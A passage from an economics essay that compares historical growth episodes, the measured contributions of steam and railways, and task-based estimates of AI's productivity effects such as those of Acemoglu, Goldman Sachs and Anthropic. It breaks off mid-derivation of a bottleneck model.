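Kremer had anticipated part of the objection. Random errors in the population figures should hide the pattern rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. The compilers of his main source also seem to have believed in sudden advances followed by stagnation, which would have biased their guesses against his finding. Three other published series gave similar results. These are good replies to the concern about random error, but the agreement among the series means less if their compilers were all guessing from the same limited evidence.

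A few early points might also be driving the fit. Kremer dropped everything before 200 BC and got nearly the same coefficient, 0.54 instead of 0.52. But the remaining data still include the Industrial Revolution, when everyone agrees that growth accelerated. In the debate about *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reported that using only the data up to 1700 gave a range for *b* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes 0, so those data can't rule out exponential growth. It excludes Kremer's value of 1, and its upper end is just below Roodman's 0.55.

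Roodman replies that the value 1 is not essential, since any *b* above 0 eventually gives a singularity. He also grants that growth may accelerate in episodes and that the data are very bad. Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola does. Christiano answers that acceleration is clearest after 1500, where the data are best, and that three exponentials fit this period terribly. I don't think we can use the figures before 1500 to decide between these two views.

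The twentieth century is a more serious problem for the hyperbola because the data are much better. According to Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Roodman's fitted curve implies that world output should grow by more than 8 percent a year in 2026, several times the recent rate.

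Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that the theory behind the hyperbola can account for the slowdown. Growth accelerated as long as more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas. When richer families began to have fewer children, more output no longer led to more people. This explanation fits the earlier history, but it implies that the acceleration won't resume unless something replaces population growth as a source of ideas. AI is the obvious candidate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether a forecaster should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent lack of it.

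### Cutting the hyperbola off

One can measure size without settling any of this. In the first table, output is ten times its starting level in year 90, and the size of the change is 4.1. If growth stops accelerating then, perhaps because the economy runs short of energy, there is no singularity, but the size in year 90 is still 4.1. If growth instead stops accelerating in year 99, after a hundredfold rise in output, the size in that year is still 37. Growth after the acceleration stops affects only later sizes. When it stops in year 90, the size in year 99 is 4.1 if growth drops back to 1 percent and 9.1 if it stays at 10 percent.

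The same applies to Roodman's curve, which reaches $500 trillion in 2037. If output would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year from 2019, the size of the change by 2037 would be about 4. That forecast could be right even if output never grew after 2037. It could also be wrong simply because growth up to then was too slow.

In Roodman's series, world output also grew 99-fold between 1820 and 2019 without becoming infinite. Kremer's figures give population growth of 0.25 percent a year between 1500 and 1800. If output had kept growing at that rate after 1820, it would have been about one-sixtieth of its actual level in 2019, so the size of the change is about 60. Using the average growth rate since 10,000 BCE instead gives about 90. These figures depend much less on the guesses about antiquity than an estimate of when output would become infinite does, because slow growth adds little over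 two centuries.

The multiples of 60 to 90 for industry and 180 or 190 for farming give forecasters a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with AI. They make it hard to dismiss a very large change as unprecedented. But two cases provide almost no evidence of how likely AI is to become a third. Their timescales also differ greatly, since farming took nearly seven thousand years to reach its multiple and industry took two hundred.

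## How much one technology contributed: steam and railways

The multiple of 60 to 90 for industry covers everything that changed between 1820 and 2019, from railways to antibiotics. Economic historians have two standard methods for estimating how much one technology contributed. They can calculate its social saving, the extra cost of supplying the same quantity of a service with the next-best technology, or use growth accounting to attribute part of each year's growth to it. Both methods give surprisingly small figures, even for the steam engine.

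### The cost of doing without

Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, writes the definition as

social saving = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *Q*₁

where *P*₀ is the price of the service with the next-best technology, *P*₁ is its price with the new one, and *Q*₁ is the quantity that people use once they have the new one. The difference in cost is what matters, but records of costs are rare, so historians use prices and assume that competition keeps the two equal.

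Suppose a railway carries 100 tons a year at $2 a ton, and a canal would charge $5. The social saving is $300 a year. If the whole economy produces $10,000 a year, that is 3 percent of output.

This calculation assumes that customers would still send all 100 tons at the canal's price. Suppose they would send only 40 tons, spending the same $200 as before. The railway saves them $3 a ton on those 40 tons, or $120. They gain less than $3 a ton on the other 60, because they would not have sent them at $5, and these gains total $63. The rise in consumer surplus is therefore $183, only 61 percent of the social saving.

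The general formula, which Leunig and others take from the economic historian Robert Fogel, is

rise in consumer surplus / social saving = (*R*^(1−*η*) − 1) / ((1 − *η*)(*R* − 1))

where *R* is the old price divided by the new one and *η* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent. When *η* is exactly 1, the right-hand side becomes ln *R* / (*R* − 1). The table gives the ratio for several cases.

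| Old price / new price | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 48% | 26% | 10% |

Fogel, who introduced social saving in the early 1960s, deliberately chose an elasticity of zero so that his figure could only be too high. Other historians had claimed that railways were indispensable to American growth, and if even an overestimate was small, that claim was wrong. But an upper bound can be a poor estimate, and this one exaggerates most for inventions whose price falls a long way and whose use expands greatly, which are the ones people most want to measure.

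Leunig's example of the Model T Ford shows how the social saving can exceed buyers' gain. Between 1909 and 1916, Ford's production line cut the car's price by $786 in 1916 dollars, to $360. Ford sold 577,036 of them in 1916, so the social saving was $453 million, about 1 percent of US GDP. The next-best technology is clearly Ford's earlier way of making the same car, but many of those buyers would not have paid three times the price. If the price elasticity of demand was 1, buyers' total gain was about half the social saving.

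*Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) shows how social savings relate to TFP. If wages and other input prices stay the same, a fall in cost is a rise in productivity. In the railway example, the money that used to move one ton now moves 2.5, so TFP in transport has risen by 150 percent. The railway's revenue is $200, or 2 percent of the economy, and 150 percent of 2 percent is 3 percent, the same as the social saving. Acemoglu's estimate for AI also multiplies a cost saving by a share of the economy.

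### Growth accounting for steam

To measure steam's contribution to British growth, Crafts adapted an equation that economists had developed for computers. With the subscript 1 for steam and 2 for the rest of the economy, it is

Δ(*Y*/*L*)/(*Y*/*L*) = *s*₁ Δ(*K*₁/*L*)/(*K*₁/*L*) + *s*₂ Δ(*K*₂/*L*)/(*K*₂/*L*) + *v*₁ Δ*A*₁/*A*₁ + *v*₂ Δ*A*₂/*A*₂

The left-hand side is the growth of output per worker. The terms with *K* are capital deepening, the growth that comes from giving each worker more equipment. In these terms, *s* is the share of national income that each kind of capital earns. The terms with *A* are TFP growth, weighted by *v*, each sector's output as a share of GDP. Steam's contribution is the sum of the two terms with the subscript 1.

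For stationary steam engines between 1870 and 1910, the calculation runs as follows:

1. In 1900 prices, a year's use of one horsepower cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, including coal, labour, interest and depreciation.
2. British engines supplied 9.659 million horsepower at the end of the period. Multiplying by the saving of £3.9 gives £37.67 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP.
3. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year, which is the TFP term.
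4. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and steam engines earned 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 points a year for capital deepening.
5. The total is 0.14 points a year.

The second step is a social saving, so it has the same upward bias, although the bias is fairly modest because the price fell by half. Crafts applies the costs of a typical Lancashire textile mill, where coal was cheap, to the whole country.

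He made the same calculation for earlier periods and for railways, which then ran entirely on steam. The table gives contributions to the growth of output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
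| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam never contributed as much as the 0.68 points a year that information technology added in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when people complained that computers were doing nothing for productivity. The comparison slightly overstates the contribution of computers, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality more thoroughly. Crafts puts the overstatement at a little under 0.2 points, which would still leave computers ahead of steam at its peak.

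The contributions in the table add up to a rise of about 23 percent in output per worker by 1910, or about 10 percent if one counts only the TFP terms. Which figure is closer depends on what investors would otherwise have done with the money they spent on engines and track. The full sum measures steam's effect only if that capital would not have existed without steam. A social saving calculation assumes that investors would have put the money into something else that paid a normal return. Some of it surely would have gone elsewhere, so the direct effect of steam by 1910 was probably a 10 to 23 percent rise in output per worker.

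The two methods also treat exports differently. Growth accounting measures what a country produces, while social saving measures what its people gain from using the technology. About half of Britain's cotton output went abroad, so as cotton became cheaper, foreigners got much of the benefit. Crafts cites Knick Harley's calculation that the British gained about 11 percent of their 1841 income from the growth of the industry. Without a correction for the falling price of exports, the figure would have been 25 percent. Ireland made computer equipment for the rest of the world, and by growth accounting, information technology contributed 3.8 percentage points a year to its growth between 1995 and 2000. The social saving was only about 0.4 points a year over 1992–99.

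### Eighty years from Watt to the peak

Watt patented his engine in 1769, and steam's combined contribution peaked in 1850–70, some 80 years later. The lag depends on which uses of steam are counted. Railways accounted for two thirds of that peak, and their contribution was highest within forty years of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830. Stationary engines, the direct descendants of Watt's, contributed most after 1870, a century after the patent.

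In 1830 Britain had only 160,000 steam horsepower, no more than it had in water power, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. A technology that small cannot add much to national growth even if it improves quickly. Crafts assumed zero TFP growth in steam power for 1800–30 because the evidence was so poor, but he notes that any plausible value would not change his main conclusions.

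Steam spread slowly because it was expensive. Steam power cost mill owners about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water remained competitive for many uses. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that had taken earlier engines 30. High-pressure engines later cut this to 5 pounds and, by the early twentieth century, to 2. But they needed boilers that could withstand the pressure, and textile mills had no suitable boiler until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

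The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated steam's social saving in 1800 at 0.2 percent of GDP, about half of it from Watt's improvements. Later technologies took effect sooner. Electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, and Crafts considers the effect of computers quite fast by comparison.

### Canals, wagons and walking

Any estimate of social saving depends on the next-best technology, which nobody observed in use at the required scale. According to Leunig, Fogel's classic study of American railroads in 1890 put the social saving from all freight at no more than 4.7 percent of gross national product, a measure close to GDP. Fogel concluded that railroads had not been decisive for American growth.

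The figure is low because most of the freight could have gone by water. If wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving would have exceeded a third of national income. For farm goods shipped between regions, which could have gone by water, it was about 1 percent. Even in Fogel's main calculation, where goods would have travelled most of the distance by water without railways, 85 percent of the saving came from avoiding wagons.

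A railway can't save a farmer more on wagons than the crop is worth, because without the railway nobody would have farmed that land. Fogel therefore made a second set of estimates in which people adapt to having no railways by abandoning farmland far from water, improving more roads, and digging 37 extra canals totalling 5,000 miles. He planned the canals from maps of the terrain as if he were going to build them. These changes cut the estimated saving on farm goods moving within regions to as little as 0.8 percent of national product, but they also make the result depend more on his judgement about what people would have done.

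Albert Fishlow, who accepted the method and studied the same railroads, thought the true saving in 1890 was at least 10 percent. Leunig concludes that nobody should treat any single estimate as authoritative when two such good historians can differ by a factor of two.

Estimates for other countries are mostly higher where the alternatives to rail were worse. Crafts lists freight savings of 4.1 percent of national product for England and Wales in 1865, which had good canals and coastal ships, and 31.5 percent for Mexico in 1910, which had little water transport. But an estimate of 18.5 percent for Spain in 1912 fell to 7 percent when a later researcher found that road transport had been cheaper than people thought. A low figure may also mean only that a country built few railways, which may explain the estimate of 0.5 percent for China in 1933.

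For many rail passengers, the next-best alternative was walking. Leunig (2005), in *Time is Money*, revised Gary Hawke's estimate that British rail passengers saved £48 million in 1865. For each first-class passenger, Hawke had used the price of hiring a whole private horse-drawn carriage, 24 old pence per mile. Leunig put the cost per person at 10 pence. Hawke had also assumed that third-class passengers would otherwise have gone by stagecoach, but witnesses at the time said that such people had walked or ridden on slow carts. These and smaller corrections reduced the saving in money to £17 million.

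Third-class passengers would otherwise have walked, so they spent £4.6 million more with railways than without them, but they saved time worth about £9.9 million. As railway travel spread to the poor, the time savings grew until they far exceeded the savings in money. In 1912, making the same journeys without railways would have taken an extra 5 billion hours, roughly a year's work for 1.8 million people. The total social saving was 13.6 percent of the GDP of England and Wales, and the consumer surplus, assuming an elasticity of 1, was 6.5 percent.

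Both figures overstate how much lower GDP would have been without passenger trains, even after the correction for demand. On Leunig's assumptions, more than half the value of the time saved in 1912 came from time outside work, which is valuable to the people who have it but isn't counted in GDP.

### Gains outside the railway

Social saving covers the benefits to people who use transport. It leaves out the gains that cheaper transport makes possible elsewhere, which economists call spillovers. In 1969 Paul David argued that cheap freight let other industries grow and lower their own costs, and suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. David gave no examples, but Leunig offers the mail-order company Sears, which had a 786-page catalogue by 1897. A business of that size would have been hard to run using canal boats.

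Estimates of spillovers have usually been smaller than David's. Crafts reports a simulation in which firms gain from being close to one another, and the total benefit of better transport is up to 50 percent larger than the usual measure. Allowing for firms that charge more than their costs added about 10 percent for Britain in the late 1990s. The literature he reviews finds almost no spillovers from steam in Britain before 1850. Birmingham and Manchester had already grown around canals, and inventors had first developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. The spillovers may have been much larger after 1850, but nobody has measured them convincingly.

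Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) argue in *Growth Off the Rails* that American railroads produced much larger gains outside transport than within it. Using county manufacturing records, they found that spending on labour, materials and capital averaged only 80 percent of revenue. In a perfectly competitive economy, firms would close this gap by expanding until extra inputs brought in no more than they cost, but monopoly pricing or difficulty in borrowing can keep firms too small. If a factory that turns $80 of inputs into $100 of goods doubles in size because a railway has brought its customers closer, society gains $20 in addition to any saving on freight.

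They then measured each county's market access, or how cheaply it could trade with people elsewhere, and found that output grew where access improved. To estimate the national effect, they removed the railroads from a model of trade between all the counties. The resulting loss of productivity in 1890, as a percentage of GDP, depends heavily on how many people would have lived in the United States without them.

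| US population without railroads | Productivity loss |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% |
| 33% lower | 14% |
| 51% lower | 20% |
| 66% lower | 26.7% |

The last row assumes that people would have left, or never come, until those who remained were as well off as they actually were in 1890. Most of this loss can be calculated by multiplying three numbers. The gap averages about 13 cents per dollar of revenue, total revenue is 1.6 times GDP, and inputs fall by 1.11 in natural logarithms, or about two thirds. The product is a fall of 0.234 in logarithms, or 21 percent. The rest of the loss comes from production moving away from the counties with the largest gaps.

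Hornbeck and Rotemberg add these losses to the direct saving on transport, for which they use Fogel's figure of 2.7 percent. If other industries are too small, most of the gain comes from the response to cheaper transport, so a social saving calculated with fixed demand, as Fogel's was, is no longer an upper limit. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, estimates the loss without railroads at 27 percent of GDP, which Fogel's canals would have reduced only to 24 percent.

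The weakest point is the gap. Without it the estimated loss would be zero, but the records cover only manufacturing, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that farms had similar gaps. If only manufacturers had them, the loss in the last row falls from 26.7 to 16.5 percent. Revenue can also exceed recorded costs because the census missed some costs.

These losses also differ from falls in GDP. If the country had 66 percent fewer people, each about as well off as before, total output would presumably be about two thirds lower. By that measure the railroads roughly tripled the American economy, although many of the missing people would have been producing something in Europe. With population unchanged, workers' real wages would have been a third lower, a much larger loss to them than 5.5 percent. The estimated contribution of the railroads therefore depends more on the choice between total output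 and output per person, and between one country and the world, than on most of the assumptions about freight.

Railroad owners received little of the benefit. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that society earned 48 percent a year on the money invested and that the companies kept 7 percent of that return. British railways returned about 5 percent a year to their investors and about 15 percent to society.

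### Technologies in combination

Suppose it costs $20 to move a ton by wagon, $5 by canal and $2 by rail. Losing only the railway would cost society $3 a ton, and losing only the canal would cost nothing on goods that already go by rail, but losing both would cost $18 a ton. Measuring each technology separately and adding the results would therefore give $3, a sixth of what cheap transport was worth. Fogel's figures show the same pattern, since the loss of the railway comes to at most 4.7 percent of national income when canals are available and more than a third when they are not.

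When technologies work better together, crediting each with only what it would add alone understates their combined contribution. On the bread island, suppose a new oven or a new yeast alone would raise output by 5 percent, but the two together raise it by 20 percent. A researcher who credits each with 5 percent would account for just over 10 percent and miss about half the gain. In growth accounting, the missing half would appear as TFP growth in the rest of the economy, with no link to either invention. The gains from redesigning factories around electric motors are a real example.

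Crediting each invention with everything that depends on it creates the opposite error. Without the oven, output would fall from 120 to 105, so the oven appears to have raised it by 14 percent. The same is true of the yeast, and compounded, the two gains come to 31 percent, when output actually rose by 20 percent. There is no correct way to divide the joint gain between the two. The whole change can be measured only by removing both at once.

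Steam's direct effect in Britain was 1.10 to 1.23 by 1910, while the whole change in output per person had a size of about 2.2 by 1900, using the middle of the earlier baselines. Cotton machinery, better farming and many smaller improvements explain some of the difference. Leunig cites an estimate that English turnpike roads alone were worth at least 1.65 percent of national income in 1815, which is about eight times as much as steam engines had been in 1800. Steam combined with other technologies probably explains some of the rest, but neither method can show how much.

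## Estimating AI's effect from the tasks it improves

Historians calculate a social saving after a technology has spread, and several of the best-known forecasts for AI use similar arithmetic in advance. The forecaster lists the tasks that AI can help with, estimates how much cheaper it makes each one, and adds up the savings. This method is based on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

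### Hulten's theorem

According to Hulten's theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, TFP in the whole economy rises by about the task's share of all costs times the proportion of its cost saved. With several tasks,

gain in TFP ≈ *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + …

where *s* is each task's share of total cost and *c* is the proportional saving.

On the bread island, a loaf costs $2.00 to make. Bakers' pay makes up 60 percent of that, and bakers spend a sixth of their time shaping dough, so shaping accounts for 10 percent of the cost, or 20 cents. A new tool cuts the cost of shaping by 20 percent, to 16 cents. The loaf now costs $1.96, and resources that used to make 100 loaves make 102.04. The theorem gives a gain of 10% × 20% = 2 percent, close to the actual 2.04 percent.

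The calculation doesn't require knowing what the bakers do with the time they save. In a competitive economy, employers move workers and equipment between tasks until the last dollar spent on each brings in the same amount, so a dollar's worth of work saved on shaping is worth a dollar elsewhere. If firms start out too small, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg argued about American manufacturers, the true gain can be larger.

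For work that people do, the cost share is the task's share of all wages times labour's share of income. On the island, this is 1/6 × 0.6.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate for the United States multiplies four factors:

1. AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by pay.
2. Employers will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
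3. On these tasks AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. This is the average of a 40 percent saving in an experiment on writing and a 14 percent gain in a study of customer support.
4. Labour makes up 57 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the total cost of the tasks falls by 15.4 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15.4 percent gives 0.71 percent, the ten-year gain in TFP that Acemoglu reported in his April 2024 draft. The published paper reports 0.66 percent, which corresponds to a labour share of about 0.53 if the other factors stay the same. The matching gain in GDP is about 1.1 percent.

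Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a total over ten years, while one of Korinek's scenarios has growth of 18 percent a year, so the difference per year is about 250-fold. AI Frontiers describes the difference as 25-fold because it compares the ten-year total with the annual rate.

In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu explained why so few tasks qualify. He ruled out occupations that involve a lot of contact with the physical world, such as construction, and those with a central social element, such as psychiatry. He thought AI could help doctors with diagnosis, but only if it became much more reliable. His lower estimate of 0.55 percent allows for tasks that are harder to learn because the right decision depends on context and there is no clear measure of success. Lichtenberg (2026) still gave Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55 percent in a June 2026 article, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’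 AI discourse*.

The inputs behind the 1.1 percent are out of date. The experiments used AI tools from 2023 or earlier, and the 23 percent came from a study of computer vision rather than of language models. O'Neill and colleagues object that low forecasts account for models like GPT-4 but not later ones. They cite a test covering ten areas of cognition on which GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. AI has advanced a good deal further since then. The 1.1 percent may still be right, because employers may be slow to use what AI can do.

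### Goldman Sachs's estimate

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could eventually raise annual world GDP by 7 percent. They began with O*NET, a database of the tasks in over 900 US occupations. They judged that AI could perform 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty (for example, working out the interest cost of financing a new building). After excluding jobs that are mainly physical or outdoors, they estimated that AI could do a quarter of US work.

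They then assumed that AI would replace workers if it could do at least half of their job, which applied to 7 percent of employment, and help them if it could do between 10 and 49 percent, which applied to 63 percent. The remaining 30 percent would see no effect. Studies of firms that had adopted AI suggested that it raised their workers' annual productivity growth by 2 to 3 percentage points. If 63 percent of workers gain 2 points a year, national productivity growth rises by about 1.3 points. Including the replaced workers, most of whom find new, slightly less productive jobs, brings the total to about 1.5 points a year for ten years.

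Most of the gain therefore comes from the studies of firms, which date from 2019 to 2022 and so mainly describe AI before ChatGPT. Firms that adopt a technology early may also have been growing faster anyway. The limit on how difficult a task AI can attempt matters just as much. If the limit is level 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the gain falls to 0.3 points a year. If it is level 6, such as analysing the cost of care in all US hospitals, the gain rises to 2.9 points. AI has improved so much since 2023 that level 4 is now too low a limit, although employers also need AI to be reliable.

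The 7 percent is a figure for the world, so it is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's 1.1 percent for the United States. It is also lower than one would expect, since the 1.4 points a year that Hatzius and colleagues give for world productivity would compound to about 15 percent over ten years. They don't explain the difference, but they expect emerging economies to benefit later, which may explain part of it. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* gives the bank's total for the United States as 15 percent, which is the fair comparison with Acemoglu's figure.

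To put this in Hulten's form, a 15 percent gain from a quarter of all tasks implies a gain of 60 percent on each. The gap with Acemoglu then has three parts:

- Goldman counts 25 percent of tasks as exposed rather than 19.9 percent, a factor of 1.3.
- Goldman does not reduce this to the tasks that are profitable to automate within ten years, a factor of 4.3.
- The implied gain per task is 60 percent instead of 27 percent, a factor of 2.2, which includes the output of replaced workers in their new jobs.

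Acemoglu's 23 percent is therefore the most important number in the dispute, and it depends partly on timing. His decade began in 2024, while Goldman's begins when about half of businesses have adopted AI, a point that electric motors and personal computers each took about 20 years to reach. Both estimates could be roughly right, but for different periods.

The bank's later forecasts changed the timing of AI's effect more than the estimated share of tasks. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* keeps the 25 percent figure but forecasts that AI will add only 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034. A year after that forecast, Briggs said in the bank's *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that his team had not yet seen much effect on productivity growth.

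### Estimates from observed use

Since 2025, economists have also been able to use records of what people do with AI. The most detailed estimate from such records comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude estimate, for 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with it. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI saved about 80 percent of that time. Some teachers developed a curriculum in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours, while checking diagnostic images became only 20 percent faster.

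Claude also estimated what share of their working time people in each occupation spend on each task. Tamkin and McCrory weighted the savings by time and pay, counted tasks that did not appear in the conversations as zero, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI over ten years without AI getting any better. This gave an extra 1.8 percent a year in labour productivity, or 1.1 percent in TFP.

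As Korinek and colleagues point out, forecasts are hard to compare because they often use different frameworks. The table puts three of them in the same form. The last column is the product of the other two and assumes that investment has caught up. The table uses Acemoglu's draft figures, so it shows 1.2 percent instead of 1.1.

| | Share of tasks affected, by pay | Gain on each task | Gain in output per worker over ten years |
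|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 1.2% |
| Hatzius and colleagues, for the US | 25% | 60% (implied) | 15% |
| Tamkin and McCrory | 11% (implied) | 161% | 18% |

*AI Economics* (2026) puts Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates through one formula and attributes the entire gap between them to the gain per task. Judging by the table, the gain per task explains most of the gap, a factor of 6, but the share of tasks also contributes a factor of 2.4. The time savings themselves, 80 and 27 percent, differ only by a factor of 3. The remaining factor of 2 in the gain per task comes from Tamkin and McCrory's use of logarithms. A worker who saves 80 percent of the time is five times as fast, and they count this as a gain of ln 5, or 1.61.

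The time savings are uncertain. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with those times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates (1 would mean a perfect ordering). This test covers only how long tasks take without AI. Nobody recorded how long users took with AI, including any time spent checking and correcting the result afterward. Earlier controlled trials found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in some cases AI made people slower. People also probably bring Claude the tasks where they expect it to help most.

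Anthropic later corrected for one of these problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company estimated Claude succeeds at about 60 percent of tasks that take less than an hour and 45 percent of those that take more than five hours, when software sends the requests. In conversations, where people can correct Claude along the way, its success rate falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. Allowing for failures cut the estimate of 1.8 percent a year by about half, which is still roughly seven times Acemoglu's figure. Models from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, give a little over half a percentage point a year because they assume that regulation, licensing and liability will slow adoption.

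### From a 20 percent saving to a 99 percent one

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, meaning that it is accurate for small changes and becomes less so as they grow. To see how much this matters, suppose the island's new tool saves 99 percent of the cost of shaping instead of 20 percent. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how readily bakers can use more shaping in place of other work. If *c* is the proportion saved, the new cost of a loaf divided by the old cost is

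[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *c*)^(1−*σ*)]^(1/(1−*σ*))

When *σ* is exactly 1, this becomes (1 − *c*)^0.1. The table shows how much more bread the island can make.

| Saving on shaping | Hulten's formula | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 10% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 12% | 17% | 40% |
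| 99% | 9.9% | 11% | 21% | 58% | 990% |

For a 20 percent saving, the formula is good enough at any elasticity. For a 99 percent saving, it gives a 9.9 percent gain in output, when the true gain could be anywhere from 11 to 990 percent. The formula is wrong here because it fixes shaping at 10 percent of costs, and that share changes as shaping gets cheaper. If every loaf needs the same amount of shaping, the share falls to 0.1 percent, and even free shaping could not raise output by more than 11 percent. At an elasticity of 2, bakers use so much shaping in place of other work that its share rises to 92 percent. That would be odd for bread, but businesses have found many new uses for computing as it became cheaper.

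Tamkin and McCrory's logarithmic calculation is exact when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If the tasks AI speeds up and the remaining ones must be done in fixed proportions, their estimated gain over ten years is about 10 percent instead of 18. They warn about this, giving the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster but still has to travel to the house.

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to allow for changing shares. If *a* is the logarithm of the gain in a task's productivity, the corrected formula is

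gain in ln(output) ≈ *s* × *a* + ½ × (d*s*/d*a*) × *a*²

The second term is negative if the task's share shrinks as it gets cheaper and positive if the share grows. In their calculations, allowing for effects like this almost tripled the estimated damage that the 1970s oil shocks did to world output, because oil's share of costs rose when it became scarce. But the correction also fails when changes are large enough. For a 99 percent saving with fixed proportions, it wrongly implies that cheaper shaping reduces the output of bread. Estimating the effect of changes that large requires specifying how all the tasks combine.

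This problem barely affects Acemoglu's estimate. With a 27 percent saving on 4.6 percent of tasks, the gain in output per worker is between 1.3 and 1.7 percent for any elasticity from 0 to 2. Critics of his figure therefore have to dispute the inputs. Anyone who thinks AI will soon do most work almost for free has to dispute the formula as well. If AI did all human work at no cost, the formula would limit the TFP gain to the labour share, 57 percent, whatever actually happened to output.

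### What the task list leaves out

An estimate based on today's tasks leaves out tasks that don't exist yet. Hatzius and colleagues cite a study by David Autor and others that found 60 percent of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. A forecaster in 1940 who correctly predicted the savings on every existing task would still have missed the work done in those new occupations. Tamkin and McCrory point out that such an estimate also leaves out the gains from reorganising production.

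The calculation also omits faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, considers this the paper's biggest problem, because Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its effect on research in a single sentence. The post suggests that even mild changes to research, such as greater use of computing, could double the rate of productivity growth. US TFP grew by about 0.7 percent a year between 2015 and 2024, so doubling that rate for ten years would add about 7 percent to TFP, ten times Acemoglu's total. The post is right that the omission could matter more than everything the calculation includes. But it only suggests that the doubling is possible, and new discoveries often take more than ten years to affect output.

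### Why the method is still useful

The method's main advantage is that each factor is visible. Someone who thinks 1.1 percent is too low can replace the 23 percent with 100 percent and find that the gain in output per worker rises from 1.2 to 5.4 percent. An equally important assumption can be much harder to find in a larger model.

The estimates also cover a short enough period to test. Fortune (2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's calculation that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first saw no effect of AI in the national figures but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. One year of data can't settle the question, and some of the increase may have other causes. But Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI adds only about 0.1 percentage points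 to annual productivity growth. If AI were adding a full point, its contribution would exceed his estimate for the whole decade within about two years.

The method also makes it harder to assume the conclusion. A forecaster who assumes that machines can do everything will get enormous growth from almost any model. To get even 15 percent growth from a list of tasks, the forecaster has to defend something like a 60 percent gain on a quarter of all paid work, and others can check both numbers against what employers do.

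## What growth models imply when most work is automated

Growth models specify how tasks combine to produce output, which matters most when machines do most of the work. Economists use them to study how far output can rise and whether growth will keep accelerating. The two answers can be very different, since output can rise quickly to a low ceiling or grow without limit at a constant rate.

### The bottleneck ceiling

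Suppose an economy needs many equally important tasks and spreads its workers evenly over them. AI then takes over a share *b* of the tasks and performs them in unlimited amounts at no cost. Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how much output would rise. In slightly different notation, output is

*Y* = (average of *x*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *x* is the amount of work that goes into a task and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, and the calculation runs as follows:

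1. At the start every task gets one unit of work, so *Y* is 1.
2. On the automated tasks, *x* becomes infinite. Because *ρ* is negative, *x*^*ρ* falls to zero, and these tasks add nothing to the average.
3. The freed workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − *b*) units of work.
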